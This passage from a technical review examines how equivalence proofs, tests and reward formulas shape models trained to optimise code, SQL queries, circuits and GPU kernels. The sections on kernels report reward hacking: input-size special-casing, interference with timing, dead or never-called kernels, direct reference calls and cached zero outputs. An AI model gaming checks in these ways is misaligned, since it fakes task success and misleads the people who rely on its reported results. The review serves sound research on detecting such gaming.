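Somebody who already has the original program would therefore gain little from the proved one. In typical use, the port ran at about a sixth of the original's speed even after optimisation, which had hardly changed its speed. The exceptions were functions whose originals also did unnecessary work. For example, a Go program for looking up command-line notes cleaned up the same search tags for every note. The Lean port did the same and ran at 0.37 times the speed of the Go function. After the agent moved the clean-up out of the loop, the Lean function was twice as fast as the Go one.

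The gains for whole applications were smaller because the rewritten functions account for only part of the running time. The geometric mean speedup was 1.864 times for the functions and 1.12 times for the applications. Speeding up the functions by 1.864 times would produce that overall gain if they took up 23% of an application's running time. The agent also had to leave input and output alone, because Lean doesn't define what reading a file or contacting a network does, so there was no way to prove that a rewrite of those operations was equivalent.

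The proofs establish that the optimised port is equivalent to the port, but only tests compare the port with the original program. If the port handles a rare option wrongly, a rewrite proved equivalent to it will too. Across the 40 projects, the ports passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. For the file archiver 7zip, the figure was 62.74%. These figures cover only part of what the programs do, because the originals themselves passed only 18,642 of the projects' 39,857 tests in the researchers' set-up, and the rest were excluded. Mutation analysis showed that the tests generated during porting also missed many deliberately inserted faults.

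The missing link to the original matters less for training. The 156 short functions and 92 application functions give 248 pairs of programs that provably behave the same, with one program in each pair having run faster. Ye and colleagues suggest training models on the agent's successful and failed attempts but haven't done so, and 248 pairs is a small training set.

Deployment requires further checks on how the verified code is compiled and run. A Lean proof is about the program as written, so users still have to trust the compiler and supporting code that turn it into a running program. Alive2 has a similar gap because it checks LLVM's intermediate language, not the machine code that LLVM produces from it. In *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues apply translation validation to that last step for one family of processors.

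Proofs might also replace the tests between an original program and its port. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) takes this approach for programs moved from C to Rust, comparing the two versions in LLVM's intermediate language. Ye and colleagues propose avoiding the port for some Rust programs. The existing tool Aeneas translates part of Rust into Lean, so an agent could optimise the Rust code directly and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal. The optimised program would run at Rust's normal speed, and users would have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

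## What does an optimiser learn when proven equivalence is rewarded?

If the reward only checks equivalence, a model can earn full reward by returning its input unchanged. Whether it learns to do so depends on what else the reward includes and how often its attempts at optimisation succeed. The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM VeriOpt*, which used Alive2's verdicts as part of the reward for a small language model that optimises LLVM's intermediate language.

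The researchers wanted the model to learn to do what `instcombine`, the part of LLVM that makes peephole optimisations, does. They ran `instcombine` on functions from the LLVM and gcc test suites to get an output for the model to imitate for each function.

### Copying before any training

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on 4,386 functions before training it. The prompt asked for the fastest equivalent code and included one worked example. Alive2 proved 73.2% of the answers equivalent, but most of these were exact copies of the input, which made up 56.8% of all answers. The researchers never wanted a copy, because `instcombine` had changed every function in the test set.

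The model also wrote 720 equivalent programs that weren't copies. Only 53 of these, or 1.2% of all the answers, were faster than the original, and 40 were slower. The model therefore had a habit of copying before it received any reward, and training could either strengthen or break that habit.

### When does attempting a change pay?

Suppose a copy earns C, a successful rewrite earns S and a failed one earns F. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, attempting a rewrite pays better than copying when

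p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, or p > (C − F) / (S − F).

If the reward is 1 for any equivalent program and 0 for anything else, C and S are both 1 and F is 0, so p would have to be greater than 1. Even a perfect optimiser would get no more reward than a model that always copied its input.

The first formula in *LLM VeriOpt* gives extra credit for resembling the output of `instcombine`:

reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

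Here t is 1 if the answer follows the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the `instcombine` output. Each is 0 otherwise. b ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the answer's text overlaps with that output.

Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.6 and a failed attempt has 0.8, because it made most of the right changes. The copy scores 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6, the failed attempt scores 1.8 and an exact match scores 4. Attempting a rewrite then has a higher expected reward than copying only if it succeeds more than 36% of the time.

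A correct optimisation that differs from the `instcombine` output earns much less than an exact match. With a similarity of 0.8 it gets 2.8, only 0.2 more than a copy, so the model would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to beat copying on average. The formula therefore encourages the model to imitate `instcombine` and gives it little reason to look for its own optimisations.

With these scores, the untrained model would have earned more by always copying. When it didn't copy, 38% of its answers were equivalent, but very few can have been exact matches. Even if all 53 of its faster programs had been exact matches, the answers that weren't copies would have earned only about 2.2 on average.

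Yet the first round of training with this formula moved the model away from copying. The share of answers that Alive2 could prove fell from 73.2% to 50.1%, and since copies normally pass, they can't have made up much more than half of the answers. The code also became faster on average. The similarity term may explain the move away from copying, because a copy with one small change that `instcombine` also makes earns slightly more than a plain copy. The model can therefore move from copying to optimising in small steps.

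### Why a group of copies teaches nothing

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. A group of four copies that each score 2.6 therefore leaves the model unchanged, even though an exact match would have scored 4.

If three of the four answers are copies and the fourth is a failed attempt, the mean is 2.4. Each copy scores 0.2 above the mean and the attempt scores 0.6 below it, so training makes copying more likely. If the fourth answer is an exact match, the mean is 2.95. Each copy then scores 0.35 below the mean and the match scores 1.05 above it, so training makes copying less likely. A model that usually copies can therefore learn to optimise only if some of its rare attempts succeed.

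In the last stage of training, the researchers switched to a formula that rewards speed. If u is the speed-up over the original, an answer that Alive2 has proved equivalent and that has u greater than 1 earns

reward = [min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))]^γ

and every other answer earns 0. U is the speed-up at which the reward reaches its maximum, and the researchers set it so that a fifth of the speed-ups from `instcombine` in the training data exceeded it. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large gains. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, doubling the speed earns 0.25 and tripling it earns 1.

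Under this formula, a copy and a failed attempt both earn 0, so any chance of a speed-up makes an attempt worthwhile. Not penalising failures suits how the researchers use the model, because they replace any answer that Alive2 doesn't accept with the original code.

A group that contains only copies and failures still provides no training signal. The untrained model produced faster code for 1.2% of functions. If each of the eight answers in a group had an independent 1.2% chance of being faster, about nine groups in ten would contain no faster code. Starting with the speed reward would therefore have wasted most of the training.

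### From copying to optimising

The training had three stages and produced four models:

1. The researchers trained the original model using GRPO and the first formula. They didn't use the result, Model Zero, as an optimiser. Instead, they collected the mistakes it made during training and Alive2's error messages.
2. They trained the original model again, this time by supervised learning. Some examples went straight to the `instcombine` answer, while others showed a failed attempt, Alive2's message and then the right answer. This produced the Warm-up Model. Further training with GRPO turned it into Model-Correctness.
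3. They trained Model-Correctness with the speed formula and no longer gave it `instcombine` answers to imitate. This produced the final model, Model-Latency.

In the second stage, the model also had to predict whether its own first attempt would pass Alive2's check. It received a reward of 1 for correctly predicting a pass, and between 0.5 and 1 for correctly predicting a failure, depending on how closely its explanation resembled Alive2's message. A wrong prediction received no reward.

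This extra reward makes copying more attractive, because a copy is the easiest program to judge. With the same illustrative scores as before, a copy with a correct prediction scores 3.6 and an exact match scores 5. A failed attempt that the model mistakes for a success still scores 1.8, so attempts must now succeed 56% of the time, up from 36%, to match the score for copying on average. The model copied very little by the end of this stage, probably because the supervised examples had already taught it to make changes that succeed.

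The table shows the results for the 4,386 test functions.

| Result | Untrained | Model-Correctness | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 3,210 | 3,926 | 3,940 |
| – exact copy | 2,490 | 59 | 67 |
| – changed but no faster | 667 | 311 | 177 |
| – changed and faster | 53 | 3,556 | 3,696 |
| Average change in estimated running time | −0.19% | −38.22% | −50.68% |

Alive2 proved 89.9% of the final model's answers equivalent, and only 1.5% of all its answers were copies. Copying fell almost entirely before the speed reward was introduced, while the model still had `instcombine` answers to imitate. The speed reward mainly made successful changes faster and reduced the number that gained nothing.

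The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from rewarding proofs, because the researchers didn't train a model on Alive2's verdict alone, or one with everything except that verdict. They also trained other models by supervised learning on the same `instcombine` answers. The final model had a higher share of proved answers and a better estimated speed than all of these, even the largest, which had 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the model beyond what supervised learning achieved.

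### How good were the optimisations?

The final model's code was an estimated 2.30 times faster than unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. The model did better than `instcombine` on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%, and tied on the rest. A compiler that used whichever version was faster would gain 17% over `instcombine` alone.

One of the test functions fills a structure with two zeros and returns it as a single 64-bit number. `instcombine` kept the instructions that write the zeros to memory and read them back, while the model replaced the whole function with `return 0`. Another function does arithmetic on constants. `instcombine` computed the result, −159, in advance, but the model left seven arithmetic instructions in place. The researchers suggest that training had discouraged the model from doing arithmetic, which language models often get wrong. A wrong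 result would fail the check, so it is safer to leave the calculation in the program. The model had stopped copying whole functions, but it still avoided changes it couldn't make reliably.

The researchers calculated the speed figures by adding up LLVM's estimated delay for each instruction, rather than by timing the programs. Each instruction counts once, whether it is in a loop that runs many times or a branch that never runs. They acknowledge that this method would fail for more complex changes, such as unrolling a loop. Unoptimised code is also easy to improve because it constantly moves variables to and from memory.

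Alive2 was inconclusive on only 1.5% of the final model's answers, but that figure would probably be higher for ordinary code. The 34,190 training pairs included only functions for which Alive2 could prove the `instcombine` output equivalent, and the researchers left out anything longer than 2,048 tokens. They built the test set the same way. They also found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because of loops. Such errors were rare because `instcombine` makes no complex changes to loops and the reward didn't encourage any.

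### Did verification make another model too cautious?

The model in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* seems to have become too cautious. It imitated Wyvern, which makes a program wait to compute a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function often ignores the argument, but adds work if the function always uses it. On about 76% of the benchmarks, the model applied this change to fewer functions than Wyvern and the programs ran more slowly. Only 9.8% of the benchmarks ran faster than with Wyvern, and the mean running time nearly doubled, from 0.110 to 0.218 seconds.

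Verification probably didn't cause this caution, although the paper says it did. The paper reports that Alive2 checked only the finished model's answers, so the model was never rewarded for equivalence during training. Only 19 programs failed the checks at first, 17 of them purely because of syntax errors, and the model corrected all 19 within nine attempts, so Alive2 can't have blocked many optimisations.

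The training data are a better explanation. Wyvern had changed only 615 of the 2,307 training functions, so a model that always left the function alone would have matched 73% of the examples. Supervised learning can also encourage copying if most of the examples show an unchanged program. The researchers kept the unchanged functions to teach the model when not to apply the optimisation, but they didn't test whether a smaller share would have made it less cautious.

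### Rewriting database queries

Researchers have also used equivalence as a reward for rewriting queries in SQL, the standard database language. Two queries can return the same rows but take very different amounts of time. *E3-Rewrite* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) came closest to rewarding equivalence alone. Its first training stage rewards only whether the new query runs and is equivalent to the original, so an unchanged query earns the full reward. The second stage also rewards reducing the amount of work the database estimates the query will take.

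This system can label two queries "equivalent" without proving it. A solver checks them first. If it can't decide, a language model judges them, and if that is also inconclusive, the system compares the queries' results on sample data.

Suppose the three parts of the reward have equal weight. An unchanged query then earns 2. A rewrite that saves a fraction g of the cost earns 2 + g if it is equivalent and 1 + g if it runs but gives wrong results, because the published formula credits the saving either way. Attempting a rewrite therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of being equivalent is greater than 1 − g. That threshold is 90% for a rewrite that saves 10% of the cost, and 10% for one that saves 90%. The model is thus encouraged to leave the query unchanged when the possible saving is small, and to try rewrites that are probably wrong when it is large.

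In tests by Xu and colleagues on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, reinforcement learning raised the share of equivalent rewrites from 90.1% to 99.6% and the number of queries that became at least 10% faster from 194 to 210. The researchers also trained a version without the execution plan, which shows which steps of a query are slow. All of this version's rewrites were equivalent, but only 163 queries became faster. It could have often copied the original query or made harmless changes that saved no time. The paper doesn't report how many queries the model returned unchanged.

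*LASER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on measured running times instead of estimates. An unchanged query receives about 0, one that takes half as long receives 1.8, one that takes twice as long receives −0.6, and one with wrong results receives −1.5. An attempt that either halves the running time or gives wrong results has a higher expected reward than copying only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. Penalising mistakes can therefore encourage copying even when copying is not rewarded.

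Li and colleagues also point out that standard GRPO can reward a poor answer for being the best of a bad group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one answer that beats three equal ones always scores 1.73, however small its lead. A correct query that takes twice as long as the original gets this score against three wrong queries, and so does a query that halves the running time against three copies of the original. *Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem with GPU kernels, where copies of the reference were probably the only answers to earn a reward.

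To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues add a second term that preserves the size of the differences between rewards. With equal weights on the two terms, the slow query scores about 1.09 and the fast one about 1.32. The researchers intended the new term to compare each query with a fixed baseline of 0, but their last step subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the baseline. Training therefore still reinforces the slow query. Even so, removing the term lowered the share of equivalent rewrites on one benchmark from 83% to 75% and raised the mean running time from 10.4 to 13.4 seconds.

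The researchers don't report a copying rate either, but the model can't have learned only to copy. A model that returned every query unchanged would have scored 100% for equivalence and saved no time. This one scored 83% and reduced the mean running time from 44.9 seconds to about 10.

The choice of training data may have helped. The researchers started with 3,000 ordinary queries and used a language model to make them slower, sometimes by reversing known optimisations. They kept a slow version only if it took at least twice as long as the original. They checked that both versions returned the same results, but couldn't do this for queries that timed out. This produced 11,675 slow queries. Training on them is close to training an optimiser on slower equivalent mutants, although a language model made most of the changes instead of a mutation-testing tool. Each slow query has a known faster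 version, so a model that returns the slow query unchanged always misses an improvement.

### Optimising circuits

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, trained a separate model to improve each circuit, written in the hardware language Verilog, and included the reference code in every prompt. The goal was usually to reduce the product of the circuit's area, delay and power use. Valid code earned 0.1, and passing the simulation tests earned another 1. The rest of the reward was 10 times the ratio of the reference's product to the new design's.

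A copy therefore receives 11.1, while a valid but wrong design receives only 0.1. A design that halves the product receives 21.1, so attempting one raises the expected reward only if the success rate is above 52%. For a design that reduces the product by 10%, the threshold is 91%, so this reward discourages attempts at small improvements.

Even so, one untrained model didn't copy the reference design in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues had this model, Qwen3-8B, write 3,200 designs for part of a commercial processor, the XuanTie C910. None of the designs worked, so the model can't have returned a working copy. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct copied most of the LLVM functions it received, so copying seems to depend on the model, the task or the prompt.

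After training, the best design for the processor reduced the product of area and delay by 59.4%. It kept the first half of the circuit unchanged and reorganised the second, so copying part of a program can be the right choice. On a benchmark of 49 circuits, the best designs reduced the product of area, delay and power by 65.1% on average. Five only equalled the reference. These may be copies or other rewrites that gained nothing, or their circuits may have had little room for improvement. The researchers report only the best design for each circuit, so the results don't show how often the models copied during training.

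In repeated runs on the processor circuit, about half of the groups near the end of training had identical rewards within the group and so provided no training signal. Some of these groups may have consisted entirely of failures, and others entirely of copies. The model could have copied either the reference or one of the earlier designs, which were also in the prompts.

None of these circuits came with a proof of equivalence. For the processor circuit, the researchers compared each design with the original on about 1,050 inputs. The circuit takes two 24-bit numbers and a one-bit setting, so it has about 560 trillion possible inputs.

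Hiding the reference from the model would prevent copying. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes Verilog and is rewarded when its code matches hidden reference code on random inputs. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) takes a similar approach to turning questions into SQL. If a query returns the same rows as the reference, a solver checks whether the match could be a coincidence. For example, "older than 30" and "30 or older" give the same answer if nobody in the database is exactly 30. The solver checks only tables with up to two rows, so it couldn't tell a query for the top two rows from one for the top three.

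Both of these systems write new code from a description, so they don't need the reference. An optimiser needs the program it is meant to improve, so its reward has to discourage copying.

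## What does an optimiser learn when tests stand in for equivalence?

Researchers who train models to write GPU kernels usually check the results with tests instead of proofs. Many use tasks from KernelBench, a set of 250 reference programs written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The model has to replace all or part of each program with its own GPU kernels. A test harness runs both programs on random inputs, compares the outputs and measures the speed-up if they match.

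Because of rounding, the outputs only have to be close. A common rule accepts an output k where the reference gives r if

|k − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

where a is an absolute tolerance and b a relative one. With both set to 0.01, for example, a kernel may return anything from 98.99 to 101.01 where the reference returns 100.

A model can earn rewards from such a check without producing a valid optimisation. Its program may behave differently from the reference and still pass, or it may behave the same but leave the slow computation unchanged.

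### Wrong programs that pass

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. KernelBench tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this. Its program returned the input unchanged if it had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test, and ran a correct kernel on any other size. The harness recorded a 374-fold speed-up. A test with negative numbers at the same size exposed the fault, which tests at other sizes would have missed.

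Other faults look accidental. In a task that rescales groups of numbers, GPT-5.5 calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This takes one pass over the data instead of two, but it loses accuracy when the two quantities are nearly equal. On the standard inputs, the errors stayed below 0.0001. Multiplying the inputs by 3 raised the largest error to 0.236.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, asked coding agents to turn 30 C programs into GPU programs. One of the programs finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The researchers gave the links random lengths from 0 to 256, which left each point with about 25 links of length 0. Those links alone connected the whole network, so every shortest distance was 0 and a program could skip most of the search. Four models exploited this, and their programs ran 24 to 78 times faster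 than the hardware's estimated limit for the original algorithm. When the researchers replaced the random lengths with measured delays between computers on the internet, no program beat the limit.

A task that solves systems of linear equations is harder to judge. In every row of the test matrices, the entry on the diagonal was larger than all the others combined. A method that repeatedly improves a guess works well on such matrices but slows down or fails on others. Five models used it in place of the original program's direct method. The researchers recorded this switch as reward hacking, but their task description had said the matrices would have large diagonal entries of this kind. If the description defines the allowed inputs, the faster programs were arguably equivalent to the original, and the researchers had described a narrower task than they wanted.

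The tolerance can also allow a useless program to pass. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-5 at the company Makora with a test that accepts a kernel if every output is within 0.001 of the reference. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. For a list of 10,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, no fraction is larger than about 0.00016, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass the test. Makora's system has other checks that might catch it.

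In three KernelBench tasks, the correct output is all zeros. One of them replaces all positive numbers with 0 and then all negative numbers with 0, so its output is always zero. A program that simply returns zeros is equivalent to the reference on every input, so even a proof checker would accept it, and it can show a speed-up of 30 to 200 times. The fault is in the tasks, and *KernelBench-Verified* leaves out all three.

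### When is lower precision a fault?

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks from the chip company Nvidia. They ran an AI agent on the tasks and flagged 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%, as attempts to game the evaluation. The most common method, used in 259 submissions (6.4% of the total), was to calculate in a less precise number format, such as 16 bits instead of 32, and convert the result back. Most of the other flagged submissions interfered with the timing to make a kernel look faster.

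The agent searched for fast programs but was not trained on the results. These percentages therefore measure how often one agent tried such tricks. A model trained on the same reward might use them more or less often.

Lower precision is faster and can still be accurate enough. Lin and colleagues allow it if the results stay within a tight tolerance. In *Omokage*, 66 programs beat the estimated limit for ordinary arithmetic by moving work to parts of the chip designed for narrower formats, and all 66 kept the required accuracy. Some split each number in two. If a format keeps only three digits, for example, a program can store 3.14159 as 3.14 plus 0.00159, multiply the pieces separately and add the results. This takes several multiplications instead of one, but the special hardware is 15 to 30 times faster at its peak.

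*Omokage* compares floating-point outputs with a reference calculated at higher precision. This avoids both a ban on narrower formats, which would reject real optimisations, and a loose tolerance, which would accept careless ones.

### Bugs outside the tested inputs

The same researchers looked for bugs that their tests had missed. A language model read the agents' programs and listed possible bugs, and a separate agent tried to trigger them by running the programs on allowed inputs. The model listed 77 possible bugs in 67 programs that had passed the tests. The agent reproduced 56, could not reproduce 11, rejected 9 and could not test one.

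As a result, the researchers failed 28 of the programs. Fourteen gave wrong outputs, and the other 14 had faults such as crashing or never finishing. A program by Claude Opus 5.5 hung on its 2.5-millionth call, which few test suites would reach. The researchers kept another 25 programs that had borderline bugs, such as reading past the end of an array without affecting the result.

The study covered 840 attempts by 28 models on 30 tasks. The 67 programs were the ones in which the model suspected a bug, so the 56 reproduced bugs don't give a failure rate for all passing programs. The agents could not see the hidden tests, so most of these bugs were probably ordinary mistakes. Keeping tests secret makes it harder to write code that only satisfies the tests, but an incomplete set of tests can still reward a buggy program.

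### How much of the speed-up was real?

*KernelBench-Verified* tested seven models from May 2026 on KernelBench and made two corrections. One required each kernel to pass on four versions of the input: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 or by −1.

The researchers' other correction was to time the reference program with a faster mode switched on. In this mode, recent Nvidia chips multiply matrices much faster but slightly less precisely, and PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code. KernelBench had timed the reference without it, so a model could show a large speed-up just by calling the standard matrix library with the mode on.

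For each task, only the fastest correct kernel from five attempts counted. GPT-5.5, the best model, had an average speed-up of 1.43 times before the corrections and 0.88 times after them, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The other six models also averaged below 1 after the corrections.

Wrong programs account for less of this fall than the faster reference does. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model had a kernel that passed the original test and failed one of the new tests. Of these tasks, 26 were single operations such as ReLU, for which shortcuts are easiest to find. The faster reference cut at least one model's speed-up by half or more on 59 tasks. On tasks that chain several operations, it lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests lowered it further to 0.85.

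After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models reviewed them for shortcuts that depended on the test inputs. Both flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers confirmed four. Some of the other speed-ups came from merging operations, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were on average 1.63 times as fast as the reference. The models could therefore optimise, but the original benchmark exaggerated how well.

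### Equivalent programs that optimise nothing

While training GPT-5, Tehrani and colleagues found six ways in which it avoided writing a useful kernel:

- It called the reference operation directly.
- It called the reference operation and passed the result through a kernel that only copied it.
- It used a kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones.
- It ran a kernel and ignored the result.
- It put the kernel behind a condition that was never true.
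- It wrote a kernel and never called it.

None of these tricks has to change the program's output, so a stronger equivalence checker wouldn't help. The kernel that adds zeros makes almost the same change as the equivalent mutant that adds 0.0 to the length of a complex number. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often each trick occurred.

Their reward formula helps explain the temptation. A wrong kernel earns 0, and a correct one with speed-up s earns

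1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

The speed-up is relative to code from TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. A kernel that only matches the compiler gets a reward of 0.55, and one that is twice as fast gets 0.77. If calling the reference is as fast as the compiled code, an attempt to double the speed must succeed more than 72% of the time to have a higher expected reward than calling the reference. Before training, only 43.7% of GPT-5's kernels were even correct. As with the proof-based rewards, avoiding the task could be safer.

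The researchers therefore gave no reward to programs whose kernels could never run, and used another copy of GPT-5 to look for the remaining tricks. After training, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Correct kernels that were no faster than the compiler's code went from 28.9% to 55.2% of all answers. The model had mainly learned to write kernels that work. Tehrani and colleagues say this is partly because their reward formula puts little weight on speed.

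Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, trained smaller models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. They describe how an earlier project, AutoTriton, gave no reward to code without a Triton kernel, but its model sometimes wrote a kernel and never called it. When they tested AutoTriton's model on single operations, about 10% of its answers used tricks of this kind.

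They therefore recorded which kernels ran and marked a program as wrong if none did. Without this check, training stopped making progress after about 50 steps. With it, cheating attempts fell from about 20% to 3% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers on chains of operations. However, a kernel that only copies its input still runs, so it would pass this check.

The models also used a more legitimate method that achieved little, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. They replaced one minor step with a kernel and left the rest to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so even making it infinitely fast would save no more than that.

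The number of programs that beat the reference by any margin kept rising during training, but the number that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. In the original formula, a wrong program earned 0 and a correct one earned 1 plus its speed-up ratio, up to a maximum of 4. A correct program with almost no speed-up therefore earned about 2, and one that was 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2. Aiming for the faster program would raise the expected reward only if the attempt succeeded more than 91% of the time.

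Liu and colleagues added a third term to the reward, the share of GPU time spent in kernels that the model had written. The reward for the lazy program is still about 2, but the reward for a program that is 1.2 times as fast and spends 86% of its time in the model's kernels is 3.06. An attempt at the faster program now has to succeed only 65% of the time to match the lazy program's reward on average. They also discarded most training examples in which the share was below about a third.

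One drawback of the new term is that a program running at half the reference's speed earns 2.5, more than the lazy program, if it does all its work in the model's own kernels. The formula allows this, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speed-up term is large enough to prevent it. In practice, the change increased the number of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast.

On chains of operations, the full training raised this share from 5.6% to 20.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Another 26% of its answers were faster than the reference by a smaller margin. When the researchers compiled the reference with PyTorch's compiler, only 0.8% of the model's programs were at least 1.2 times as fast. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6% in the same comparison. An existing compiler could therefore have provided most of the larger gains.

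*SuperCoder* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to speed up assembly code, the readable form of machine code, with tests checking its output. About 95% of its programs passed the tests, which were the only evidence that they were equivalent. On average, its programs were almost 1.5 times as fast as code from gcc's highest optimisation setting. But the prompt included that gcc code, and the results depended on it. The model had learned to improve a compiler's output, which is easier than producing fast assembly code from the original C program.

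### How often do the checks make mistakes?

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, examined six validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels in projects like these. They took four from published code and rebuilt two from written descriptions. Their audit has three requirements:

- The kernel's outputs must match the reference on valid inputs.
- The kernel must do the main calculation itself if the task requires this, instead of passing it to a library.
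- The measured time must cover all the work that produces the output.

The researchers planned 16 tests of each kernel's outputs. They set the tolerance for each input by running the reference with both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and measuring how far the results differed. To detect library use, they replaced the result of a suspicious library call with random noise and checked whether the program's final output changed. This exposes a kernel that only copies a library's result, because the copy would contain the noise.

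Of the 716 kernels audited, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 remained undecided. Excluding undecided kernels, 51.7% to 66.9% of those a validator had accepted failed the audit, depending on the validator. Each validator also rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%.

The 716 kernels include eight handwritten kernels and 60 controls designed to call libraries. Only the last column of the table includes them. A kernel can have both wrong outputs and forbidden library use.

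| Validator | Tolerance | Accepted and decided | Failed the audit | Wrong outputs | Forbidden library use | False rejects, out of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 294 | 49.7% | 8.8% | 43.2% | 15 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 386 | 62.2% | 6.2% | 57.0% | 17 |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 426 | 63.8% | 10.3% | 57.0% | 9 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 366 | 61.2% | 5.2% | 57.7% | 21 |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 363 | 58.1% | 11.0% | 50.1% | 11 |
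| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 317 | 52.4% | 10.4% | 44.8% | 14 |

The tolerance for KernelBench is the one for 32-bit numbers. Liu and colleagues built KernelGYM for *DR. KERNEL*, but the version in this audit lacks their check for cheating.

Most of these failures are unrelated to equivalence. Only 5.2% to 11.0% of the accepted kernels had wrong outputs. Most of the other failing kernels passed the main calculation to a library, which can give exactly the right answer. Li and colleagues introduced the ban on this themselves, and the original prompts for the two largest collections of kernels did not forbid library use in general.

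One handwritten kernel for part of a language model spent 99.6% of its GPU time in library code. All six validators accepted it, but the audit failed it. Two human reviewers considered it acceptable because, according to its description, it left the matrix multiplications unchanged.

These reviewers examined 120 kernels without seeing the verdicts of the audit or the validators, and allowed library use if the kernel declared it. By their labels, the audit caught an estimated 96% of bad kernels but also failed 37% of good ones. For the two largest collections, the reviewers' labels imply that 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels were bad, compared with the audit's 56% to 71%. Much of the disagreement is about what the rules should be, and the reviewers disagreed with each other on 29 of the 120 kernels.

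The table also suggests a trade-off between accepting wrong kernels and rejecting good ones. The validator with the strictest tolerance, robust-kbench, had the smallest proportion of wrong outputs among the kernels it accepted, but it also rejected the most good kernels. KernelGYM, which had a loose tolerance and no other checks, wrongly rejected only 9 kernels, but the proportion of wrong outputs among those it accepted was about twice as high. The validators differ in other ways too, so the tolerance may not explain all of this.

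A strict relative tolerance is especially hard to meet for outputs near zero. One kernel that passed the audit had a relative error of 34% on one output, although none of its outputs was off by more than 0.0000002. Other faults have little to do with tolerance. At least one validator accepted a kernel that was right on its first call but badly wrong on its second and third.

The largest collection in the audit came from CUDA-L1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to speed up GPU code. Of its 241 kernels, 2 passed, 148 failed and 91 were undecided. The audit found forbidden library use in 136 and wrong outputs in 25. Of the 229 kernels in a collection from AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents, 94 passed and 120 failed. The difference doesn't prove that training taught CUDA-L1 to rely on libraries, because its prompts may have allowed that and the two collections differ in other ways.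 At least 17 of CUDA-L1's failures came from kernels that did not build on the researchers' machine and fell back on PyTorch.

One CUDA-L1 kernel, for a KernelBench task whose answer is always zero, stored a block of zeros and returned it on later calls without doing any visible work on the GPU. The outputs matched at first, but when a reviewer created a fresh copy of the program, the copy returned nothing.

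## How do wrong verdicts and noisy timings change what is learned?

All of these checkers make mistakes, and a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. The harm depends more on which rewrites the wrong verdicts favour than on how many verdicts are wrong.

### Errors that affect all rewrites alike

Suppose a checker passes a correct rewrite with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. Let v be the true value of the rewrite, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

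f + (s − f) × v.

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a correct rewrite earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, a gap of 0.7. With a perfect checker, the gap would be 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the constant f, so only the gap, s − f, affects training. As long as s is greater than f, the errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If the two are equal, the verdicts carry no information, and if f is greater, training favours wrong programs.

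*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, uses the same formula. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on what kind of answer it is.

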